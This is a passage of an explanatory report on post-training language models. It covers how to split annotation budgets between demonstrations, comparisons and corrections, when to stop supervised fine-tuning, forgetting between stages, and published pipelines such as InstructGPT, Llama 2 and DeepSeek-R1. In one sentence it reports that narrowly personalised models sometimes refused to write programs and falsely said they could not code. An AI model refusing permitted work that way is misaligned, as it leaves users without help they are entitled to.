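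A tolerance of 10% is also more generous than it sounds, because a model whose accuracy in maths falls from 80% to 72% makes 40% more mistakes. A percentage of the score means even less for helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured with a reward model, because reward model scores usually have no fixed zero. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 with the larger budgets, so the untrained model reached 87% of the trained score. Adding ten to every score would raise this to 98% without changing any answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the region for this model may be wide simply because training hardly helped.

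Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed tolerance in points, set as a percentage of the smallest model's best score. The pattern of wider regions in larger models largely held for Qwen, but for Llama in maths, the 8-billion-parameter model's region shrank to a single ratio. The smallest Llama model was so much worse at maths that 10% of its score was a very small margin for the larger one. They reasonably prefer the relative measure for developers who want to keep most of a model's performance. But the wider regions don't show that larger models lose fewer points from a poor split.

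The remaining differences come from what each team tested. Wang and colleagues left budgets under 5,000 out of their main analysis because the results were noisy. SFT alone did best below 1,000 examples, so their main analysis omits the budgets where the choice of split could matter most. When they included budgets down to 1,000, the trends held but weakened, especially for instruction following.

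The five ratios are also far apart. A second test on two tasks added the points halfway between them and gave similar results, but its lowest share above zero was still 12.5%. A region that appears to begin at 25% might therefore begin at 5%, and its measured width can't be used to judge shares such as 1% or 10%, which Raghavendra and colleagues used to repair the cold start.

The teams trained and scored their models differently too. Wang and colleagues used learning rates a fifth as high as those of Raghavendra and colleagues, and mostly trained on the data once instead of twice. Training less could make different splits look more alike, though doubling the learning rate didn't change the overall pattern for Llama on instruction following. To score summaries, Wang and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary.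 Word overlap may miss differences that matter to readers.

### Results on other tasks

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. They divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning for a model that predicts what proteins do, and tested it on species in the training data and on two species they had left out. A perfect score is 1.

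| Share for SFT | Familiar species | New species |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.32 |

In these results, any SFT share from 20% to 80% is near-optimal at a tolerance of 10%, but small shares do best and the extremes do badly. *SPEAR* (2026) reports a similar curve for a small model learning maths from a larger one. It raised the SFT share in steps of 10%, and 30% worked best. The second stage was reinforcement learning in both cases, so these results are better evidence about when to stop buying demonstrations than about the value of human comparisons.

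Fesser and colleagues also found a case where choosing the midpoint would fail. They trained a model to pick promising drug targets, dividing eight passes through a dataset between SFT and reinforcement learning. On familiar diseases, accuracy was 82% to 85% with one to three passes of SFT and 86% with all eight, but only 64% with five. At a tolerance of 5%, the near-optimal region therefore has a large gap. Its midpoint is four and a half passes, close to the five passes that gave the worst result. A second model showed no gap, and Wang and colleagues generally found regions without gaps. Still, a developer should look at all five results before choosing the midpoint.

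In the same experiment, the best number of SFT passes depended on whether the model had seen the disease in training. Eight passes were best for familiar diseases, but on a new disease accuracy was 57% with eight passes and 78% with one, the best result. *EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar conflict when dividing 100,000 examples. Accuracy on familiar tasks rose until SFT's share reached about 70%, while accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was highest at 10%, the smallest share tested.

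Both main allocation studies trained models on data made for the task they tested. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether their regions would hold for a model trained on general data and tested on something specific. Users of a chat assistant will ask for things its training data never covered, so its developer has some reason to choose a share of demonstrations towards the lower end of the region.

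### When demonstrations and comparisons have different prices

Raghavendra and colleagues replotted their Llama results for maths and instruction following, assuming that a demonstration cost 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a comparison. SFT alone was worth choosing only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. At most price ratios, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons.

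Wang and colleagues tried demonstrations at one, two, five and ten times the price of a comparison. In maths and summarization, the near-optimal region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. They also measured the budget in computing time, of which a demonstration uses about half as much as a comparison because DPO is slower than SFT. With this budget, the region narrowed sharply. For Llama models in maths, it shrank to a single ratio for the smallest model and covered only a quarter of the range for the largest, even at a tolerance of 10%.

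When demonstrations and comparisons differ in price, each one's share of the budget differs from its share of the examples. Suppose a developer has $10,000, demonstrations cost $5 each, and comparisons cost $1 each. If the developer spends 25% of the money on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons, it gets 500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons, so demonstrations make up about 6% of the examples.

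The difference is much larger for specialist work. If lawyers cost $1,200 per demonstration and $20 per comparison, spending 25% of a $100,000 budget on demonstrations buys about 20 of them and leaves enough for 3,750 comparisons. For demonstrations to make up 10% of the examples, the developer would have to spend 87% of the budget on them. Neither team tested prices this far apart.

It would help to know whether avoiding a cold start takes a certain share of demonstrations or a certain number. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the cold start by making 10% of their 10,000 examples demonstrations, but they kept the total fixed, so their experiment can't separate the two. A thousand demonstrations from lawyers would cost $1.2 million. If the model mostly needs to learn a format, less specialised writers or another language model could probably write most of them, and the developer could save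 the lawyers for comparisons that depend on legal judgement.

### Who made the training data

Much of the data in both studies was machine-generated. Wang and colleagues largely reused the datasets that Raghavendra and colleagues had assembled, so the two studies share any distortion that machine-generated data caused.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posters' own summaries | People's choices between summaries |
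| Helpfulness | Mostly machine-written answers that people rated highly | The highest- and lowest-rated answers to the same prompt |
| Instruction following | Machine-written answers | Machine-made pairs |
| Maths | GPT-4o's solutions, with wrong answers removed | A trained model's answers, scored by GPT-4o |

None of these demonstrations came mainly from annotators writing the best answer they could. The Reddit posters wrote their summaries for other readers, and Scheurer and colleagues found that summaries written for the purpose were usually better. Better demonstrations might teach more per example, which would favour spending more on them, but fewer examples from skilled writers might be enough to get a model past a cold start, so the budget for them could be smaller.

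The machine-made comparisons could also distort the results. GPT-4o scored the maths answers using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Human annotators who disagree about a quarter of the time would provide less information per comparison, so a developer might need more comparisons for the same effect.

For maths, Raghavendra and colleagues compared GPT-4o's solutions with the human-written originals. Scores differed slightly between the two sets but improved with more data in much the same way. This is reassuring for grade-school maths, where a solution is right or wrong, but it is weak evidence about tasks that depend on taste.

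### A few demonstrations for one person's style

One person who wants a model to write like them can't supply thousands of examples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) showed that fewer than ten demonstrations could be enough with the models of that time. Its method, DITTO, first trains the model briefly on the person's texts. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's text to each of them. As the model improves, it writes new answers, and training also ranks later answers above earlier ones.

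A few demonstrations can therefore produce any number of comparisons without further human work. This relies on the person's text nearly always being better than the model's. That is true almost by definition when the model is learning to imitate the person's own style, but a model that had become better at maths than its demonstrator would learn to prefer worse answers.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, and SFT won 65% of its own. In a study with 16 people who each gave four example emails, DITTO won 69% of the time and SFT 56%. Prompts the participants wrote and refined themselves won only 47%.

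One of the researchers then compared demonstrations with ordinary comparisons by writing four demonstrations and labelling 500 pairs of the model's outputs. Training on the pairs never produced the style that the four demonstrations had taught, because the model's outputs were too far from it. When the outputs came from a model that had already trained on the demonstrations, the comparisons helped more, but 500 still weren't enough to match DITTO.

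The test involved only one person, who judged the pairs with the ideal emails in mind. The pairs were sampled at random, and choosing more informative ones would probably have narrowed the gap. Even so, the result agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that very small budgets should go to demonstrations.

Four demonstrations were enough only because the starting model had already learned from other people's data to follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues tried SFT and prompting with examples on a base model, both won only about 10% of the time against DITTO on the instruction-trained model. They suspect that a handful of examples can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person. The narrow training also made the personalised models sometimes refuse to write programs and reply that they had no idea how to code. The team avoided this by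 keeping the personal style in a small add-on that they switched off for other tasks.

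## When to move from imitation to preference training

DITTO works only as long as the person writes better than the model, and imitation in general has a similar limit. Once the model has nothing left to learn from people's demonstrations, a developer gains more by asking people to judge what the model writes. That point is hard to identify because a model's scores can keep rising during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) while it becomes a worse starting point for later training. Some researchers would avoid the switch by training on demonstrations and comparisons together.

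### The demonstrator's ceiling

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives every response the same probability as the demonstrators do. Perfect imitation therefore produces summaries that are, on average, only as good as the demonstrators'. If annotators leave out an important detail in 30% of their summaries, so will the model, and training on more summaries from the same people won't lower that rate. PyTorch's introduction to post-training gives the example of a chess model that copies Magnus Carlsen's moves. The model can reach his level but can't surpass it through imitation.

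A model trained by imitation can become slightly better than the annotators it learns from. If ten annotators each make different mistakes, a model that always picks the most probable wording may avoid most of them and outperform all ten. A developer can also discard the weaker demonstrations. Neither of these helps when the annotators share a limitation, for example if none of them can write a good summary of a legal dispute.

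Comparisons can take the model past this ceiling because people can often recognise a better summary than they could write. Kaufmann and colleagues note that judging is much easier than demonstrating and doesn't require near-optimal performance from the person. Suppose half of a model's summaries are good, and an annotator shown one good and one bad summary picks the good one 84% of the time. If the developer shows the annotator random pairs and keeps the choice from each, 67% of the chosen summaries will be good. A model that learned to write like the chosen ones could then produce new pairs, and a second round would raise the share to 82%. The annotator never has to write anything, only to choose better than chance. (A bias that most annotators share would still lead the model astray.)

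Comparisons also address the model's own mistakes directly. The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the human's text, so SFT doesn't evaluate the model's own outputs. Suppose the model ends every summary with a cheerful remark. Demonstrations without such remarks discourage them only indirectly, by making other endings more likely. Labeling a summary without the remark as better than one with it trains the model directly against the remark.

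### Why judging can be easier to learn than writing

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can learn from comparisons in one step, so a developer needs a reason to train a reward model on them first. Researchers call training offline when it uses a fixed set of outputs, and online when it uses new outputs that a reward model scores. The reward model learned from the original comparisons, so online training adds no information about what people want.

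Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same model. Leave out the starting model for simplicity. Offline training then uses the log-probability of a response as its score, so the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ( log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) )

Online training fits a reward function r and then finds the policy that gives each response a probability proportional to exp r(x, y). Putting that policy into the formula above gives σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), which is the reward model's own prediction. If policies and reward models can represent the same set of functions, both routes optimize the fit to the same choices.

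They prove something similar for demonstrations. SPIN trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own output, much as DITTO does. In a simplified linear version of SPIN, the expected update equals SFT's, because the part from the model's own outputs averages to zero. The proof doesn't cover DITTO, which uses DPO's nonlinear loss, but it is a reason not to assume that turning demonstrations into comparisons adds anything.

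In practice, online training does better. Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models, keeping the SFT model, the comparisons and the training settings the same. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones formed a new pair. GPT-4o rated the online version's summaries better. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, with no further human labels. When the researchers reduced the number of comparisons, the online advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

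They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make training easier even when they contain no new information. Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model, so its advantage can't depend entirely on reward models making better use of varied comparisons. Both versions used the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a stronger penalty can't fully explain the advantage either. Reward models did generalise better than policies to unfamiliar summaries, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining.

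The remaining explanation is that a good judge can be simpler than a good writer. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to make the right turn at every point. Neural networks may need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. A reward model could therefore learn to judge from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning would then only have to search among policies that do well under a fairly simple judge, whereas offline training searches among all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

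If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one point for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. In the other case, they scored summaries by word overlap with a human reference, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference and could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement in that case.

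The word-overlap test is more convincing, because a second round of offline training still raised the score slightly, so the model had room to improve. When summaries were only two words long, offline training may already have come close to the best possible summary. All the tests concern summarization, and most use GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

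If they are right, moving to comparisons and a reward model should help most when a simple standard separates good outputs from bad ones, such as whether the article supports every claim. It should help less when the standard is as detailed as the output. One person's writing style may be such a standard, which would fit the finding that four demonstrations taught a style better than 500 comparisons did.

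### When to stop supervised fine-tuning

Deciding when to stop SFT is different from deciding how many demonstrations to buy. A developer can train on 5,000 demonstrations once or thirty times for the same annotation cost. Wang and colleagues found that many splits of the annotation budget work about equally well, but the number of passes may still matter.

The simplest rule is to end SFT when its metrics stop improving. *What Broke & Why* recommends moving to reinforcement learning once the loss and next-token accuracy level off. In its example, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 and accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. The rule suits the book's use of SFT partly as a low-cost check that the data and code work. However, these metrics measure how well the model imitates, which is not the same as how much it can still improve.

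In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on maths to see whether scores after SFT predict scores after reinforcement learning. For one Llama model, SFT scores explained only 43% of the variation in the final results. Training on the same examples eight times gave better scores after SFT than training on them twice, but worse ones after reinforcement learning. Choosing only the shortest examples had a similar effect. In some cases a model with better SFT scores ended up substantially worse than one that had skipped SFT. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that stronger SFT models could score lower than weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning.

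A likely cause is that long SFT makes the model overconfident. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a four-billion-parameter model at different points in its SFT on maths. Entropy here measures how much the model's next token varies. The last two columns give the percentage of test problems the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of several attempts.

| Length of SFT | Training loss | Entropy | One attempt | Several attempts |
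|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| Moderate (2 passes) | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Long (32 passes) | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

After 32 passes, the model did slightly better on a single attempt, but its attempts had become so alike that it solved fewer problems when given several. Reinforcement learning then improved it much less than it improved the moderately trained model. A developer who watched only the training loss or the single-attempt score would have wrongly chosen the 32-pass model.

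The loss of variety matters because later training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. Suppose a better way of summarising appears in 5% of a model's outputs, and further SFT cuts that to 0.1%. The chance that it appears at least once in eight samples falls from 34% to 0.8%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this worse, as it does in a cold start. The loss of variety also affects annotators, who can't express a preference between two nearly identical summaries.

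Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, suggest stopping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the variety of the model's outputs peaks. They measure variety by entropy or by self-BLEU, a score for how much the outputs overlap. In their maths experiments, the model with the best SFT score often wasn't the best one to start reinforcement learning from, and stopping at peak variety consistently led to better results after reinforcement learning. The model could drift too far from its starting point even before ordinary overfitting began. They also built a training loss, AESL, that scales back training at the level of individual tokens and short stretches of text, which improved results further.

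Entropy can't be the only criterion, because in the table above it was highest after the shortest training, when the model solved far fewer problems. A developer needs a model whose answers are varied and sometimes right, and success within several attempts measures both. Kang and colleagues found that this measure, with a large number of attempts, predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better than the usual SFT score. So did the loss on held-out examples, which rises when the model starts to memorise its training data. They suggest ruling out any model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.

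Held-out loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop SFT. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that popularised the sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, the held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. Those scores and ratings were for the model after SFT, so they don't show whether 16 passes were best for the final model, after reinforcement learning.

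*When RL Fails after SFT* argues that the right stopping point is hard to find reliably in advance. Developers often have to start reinforcement learning from several saved versions and see which does best, which is expensive and noisy. The paper instead repairs an overtrained model by averaging its parameters with those of the base model, then resetting the neurons most responsible for the model's overconfidence. This consistently restored gains from reinforcement learning on maths and agentic tasks. Chen et al. (2026) protected variety during SFT by adding an entropy term to the loss, which raised maths scores after reinforcement learning by an average of 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

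These findings needn't conflict with advice to train for longer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that several passes are important when SFT is the only stage, but that too many can hurt when reinforcement learning follows. Two passes also seem better than one. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, training twice on half the examples beat training once on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. This helps developers who pay for demonstrations, because reusing them requires no extra annotation.

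Some models may not need SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model from scratch and tried reinforcement learning at several points along the way. It worked very early in pretraining and often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The choice of pretraining data mattered more than the model's size. This suggests looking at what the model can already do. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) name the success rate of the model's attempts as one of two conditions for effective reinforcement learning. The model learns little when that rate is close to zero, as in a cold start, or close to 100%, because nearly all its attempts then have the same outcome.

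Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems that a program can mark. For tasks that need human judgement, a developer could ask annotators to compare the model's outputs with fresh demonstrations, without saying which is which. If they choose the model's outputs about half the time, the model has roughly reached the ceiling set by the demonstrators. Meta did something similar with Llama 2 in 2023. It found that the SFT model's outputs were often as good as what annotators wrote by hand, and moved annotation effort to comparisons. The developer could also check that the model isn't too rigid by showing annotators several outputs for the same prompt and asking whether one is clearly best. If they usually can't tell the outputs apart, more comparisons won't help much.

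### Forgetting between stages

Moving to a new stage can erase some of what the model learned in the previous one. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this makes separate stages a poor choice. They judge a model by a weighted sum of its two losses:

w · L(preference) + (1 − w) · L(SFT)

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer cares about fitting the comparisons relative to the demonstrations.

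Suppose a model has a single adjustable number. The demonstrations fit best when it is 0, the comparisons fit best when it is 1, and each loss is the squared distance from the value that fits best. With equal weights, the best compromise is 0.5, where the weighted loss is 0.25. Training in stages ends at 1 if comparisons come last, or at 0 if demonstrations do, and the weighted loss is 0.5 either way. Longer training doesn't help, because each stage only moves the number closer to that stage's own target.

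Fernando and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of language generation, two-stage training on some datasets stays a fixed distance from the best compromise however long it runs. They argue that DPO's penalty for drifting doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it applies to the prompts in the comparisons and not to those in the demonstrations.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT are two ways to train on both demonstrations and comparisons. At each step, ALRIGHT trains on a comparison with probability w and on a demonstration otherwise. It provably approaches the best compromise between the two losses as training continues. MAXRIGHT checks which weighted loss is further from its own best value and trains on that one. Both methods need about as much compute as training in separate stages, while calculating both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58%.

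They tested the methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using three balances between the two kinds of data. The table gives the range of results across those balances. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in the comparison dataset.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 72.7–73.2 | 57.2–65.6 |
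| Both losses at every step | 72.3–73.5 | 81.9–88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5 | 85.8–88.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2 | 83.8–86.6 |

The difference in win rate is large, while the difference in general knowledge is small and inconsistent. But the theorem has limited relevance to ordinary pipelines, because it shows only that some datasets cause problems and its proof covers preference training followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

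The order of SFT and reinforcement learning probably matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities significantly better than SFT does, even when both do equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model, while SFT can move the model arbitrarily far. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, link reduced forgetting to training on the model's own outputs. If so, a model should forget less when its training ends with reinforcement learning than when it ends with SFT. Ordinary DPO may not have this advantage, because it trains on a fixed set of outputs.

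The measure is also questionable for a developer who wants the model to outperform the demonstrators. If comparisons teach the model to write better summaries than the annotators did, it should give the annotators' summaries a lower probability. The SFT loss will then rise, which Fernando and colleagues would count as forgetting. Their measure makes more sense when the two datasets teach different skills. In their experiments, the demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to general instructions and the comparisons came from human conversations with an assistant, so both taught something worth keeping.

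*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) defends separate stages more directly. Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the SFT results behind many of the claims that methods combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning beat the usual sequence. One bug discarded most of each batch of training data before the model could learn from it, and another gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. Fixing both raised a model's average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0.

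With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six maths tests, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best combined method. With a Llama model that initially knew less maths, sequential training led by 43.7 to 21.5. Even with 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT instead of 500, it beat the combined methods on maths and used less compute. SRFT did better on tests outside maths, by 62.5 to 59.9. *SRFT* (Fu et al., 2026) reports a 9.0% improvement on maths over reinforcement learning without SFT, but that comparison doesn't show whether combining the stages beats doing them in sequence.

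Limozin and colleagues studied demonstrations written by another model and answers that a program can check, with no human comparisons, so their results don't refute those of Fernando and colleagues. The results are still a good reason to be careful with any claim that mixing beats separate stages until someone has checked how well the separate stages were trained.

A developer may also have reason to return to demonstrations later. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, point out that it is hard to take a model beyond its existing abilities with reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. If a model never succeeds at a certain kind of legal summary, a few new demonstrations might help more than thousands of comparisons between its failed attempts.

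### Learning one reward function from both kinds of data

Fernando and colleagues still use demonstrations as text to imitate. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use them as evidence about the reward function, as in the choice model for robots. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns only from comparisons and ignores whatever the demonstrations reveal about people's goals. Their method chooses the reward function r that maximises

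w · E[ log π(y | x) ] + E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

The first average is over demonstrations, weighted by w, and the second is over comparisons. The policy π is the best policy for r after the usual penalty for drifting, so it isn't fit separately. A good reward function therefore has to explain people's choices and also make their demonstrations look sensible. When w is zero, the demonstrations have no effect and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

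Li, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on language models and simulated robots, and report that it beat both the usual pipeline and DPO by large margins. The advantage was greatest when one kind of data was scarce or poor, which makes sense because another source of evidence helps a reward model most when it has few comparisons. In the beach-date example, adding a demonstration to a single comparison made the developer far surer of the annotator's goal. But the method needs more computation, because every change to the reward function also changes the best policy, and it has to keep updating both.

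In principle, this approach can outperform the demonstrators, because a person's imperfect summary may still reveal what they were aiming for. But it also lets bad demonstrations damage the reward model. Suppose the hurried annotator wanted coverage but wrote summary E ("Beach date. Terrified. Help!"), then correctly chose A over D. Joint learning would put the probability that they wanted coverage at only 27%, compared with 65.3% from the comparison alone. In a pipeline with separate stages, the careless summary would affect the starting model but not the reward model. Joint training is therefore most attractive when comparisons are scarce and the developer trusts the demonstrators. If comparisons are plentiful and the demonstrators are unreliable, leaving the demonstrations out of the reward model is safer.

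### What developers have done

Published pipelines show what developers did, not what would have worked best. A company rarely trains a full-size model several times to compare training orders, and its choices also depend on deadlines, available data and how it organises its staff. Kang and colleagues note that separate teams often run SFT and reinforcement learning, each with its own performance targets. This split could easily lead the SFT team to train for too long.

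InstructGPT and Llama 2 have the clearest records of human data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then had annotators rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without new human labels. Demonstrations covered 28% of the labelled prompts. If each pair of outputs in a ranking counts as a separate comparison, each ranking contains 6 to 36 comparisons, and the share of demonstrations falls to between 1% and 6%.

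Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540 and gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons, so demonstrations were about 2% of the examples. Even if each demonstration had cost ten times as much as a comparison, demonstrations would have been about 16% of the total cost. Meta had first tried much larger public sets of demonstrations but got better results from fewer, carefully written ones.

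OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's comparisons from the outputs of SFT models and some from those of later versions. Meta collected new comparisons every week and used them to train a series of improved chat models. It kept collecting them because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the chat model's outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

OpenAI also saw forgetting when reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests. The company mixed ordinary pretraining text into that stage, which reduced the decline. This is a form of joint training, though it protects what the model learned in pretraining rather than what it learned from demonstrations.

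Since then, developers have replaced many of the human labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used people's comparisons to train for helpfulness, but had a model judge harmlessness using a short list of principles. Olmo 3 paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one, which required no human judge. Maths and programming tasks don't need a human judge either when a program can check the answers.

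The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It began with SFT on thousands of worked solutions, mostly written by models and partly cleaned up by people, then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 others, and trained the base model again on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second set of demonstrations came largely from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, which is one way to get more out of imitation without finding better human writers.

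Later that year, Meta described a different order for Llama 4, with light SFT followed by reinforcement learning and then light DPO. It removed the SFT examples it considered too easy, more than half of the data, because too much SFT could restrict what the model explored later. Kang and colleagues discuss this alongside DeepSeek's view that an initial SFT stage is necessary, and other research in which models did better without SFT. DeepSeek and Meta don't necessarily disagree, since a model can need some SFT and still be harmed by too much.

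By 2026, the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of human effort. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes SFT on more than 240 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion. At about 1,000 words an hour, people would need more than 200 million hours to write that much. Even if the model saw every example ten times, people can't have written most of the examples specifically for SFT.

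*IQuest-Q1* outlines a reinforcement learning stage in which automatic evaluators check whether the model completed a task. Developers still have to decide what caused each failed attempt. The design trains the model on its own mistakes, ignores failures caused by the computing environment, and discards attempts when the evaluator was broken. Feedback can therefore still be unreliable when automatic checks replace annotators, and people still have to write the tests and find out when they are wrong.

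## Using corrections once a system produces usable output

A correction revises the system's own output, so the effort it takes and its value both depend on how good that output is. Rewriting a very poor summary takes about as long as writing a new one, while checking a nearly perfect summary can take several minutes and lead to only one changed word. Corrections are most useful after demonstrations have taught the system the basics and before its mistakes become rare.

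People seem to notice on their own when a system's output is too poor to correct. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 15 people taught a robot arm tasks such as carrying a cup close to a table. With two of the four learning methods, participants could correct part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating all of it. But after two demonstrations, the movement was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating the whole task.

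### When correcting is worth the time

Suppose checking a summary against its article takes *a* minutes, fixing each error takes *f* minutes, writing a new summary takes *w* minutes, and comparing two existing summaries takes *k* minutes. Correcting a summary with *n* errors then takes *a* + *f* · *n* minutes.

A demonstration and a correction both show how the wanted text differs from what the system would write, so count each as worth n points, one per error. Count a comparison as worth one point. Correcting then yields the most points per minute when

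a / (k − f) < n < (w − a) / f

Above the upper limit, writing a new summary is faster than fixing the old one. Below the lower limit, annotators spend so much of their time checking good text that comparisons yield more. Correcting is never better than comparing if a comparison takes no longer than a single fix.

Suppose checking takes three minutes and each fix two, as in the earlier estimate of an edit's price, while writing takes fifteen and comparing four. Correcting is then the best choice between 1.5 and 6 errors per summary:

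| Errors per summary | Points per hour from correcting | From writing afresh | From comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 15 |

The number of errors can be an average over many summaries, so a developer could estimate it by timing annotators as they correct a few dozen. The model is crude, though. A summary of the wrong article contains, in a sense, one error, but the annotator has to rewrite the whole summary to fix it. The hundredth correction of the same mistake is also much less useful than the first.

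### Labels for the situations a system reaches

Corrections also show a system what to do in situations that it gets into itself, an advantage this model leaves out. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why demonstrations alone may not. Suppose a system copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert encountered. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and may keep making mistakes until the task ends. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if one mistake never led to another.

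Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary imitation. The system then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the system on everything and repeats the process. The extra cost is then at most about

u · T · ε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

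Ross and colleagues tested this on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Extra laps from a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about one lap of labels per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the system trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never shown how to get free.

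Even DAgger can waste labels on a very poor system, because such a system reaches situations that won't matter once it improves. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert take control some of the time in early rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, halving the expert's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. The difference is small, but the reasoning also supports starting with demonstrations.

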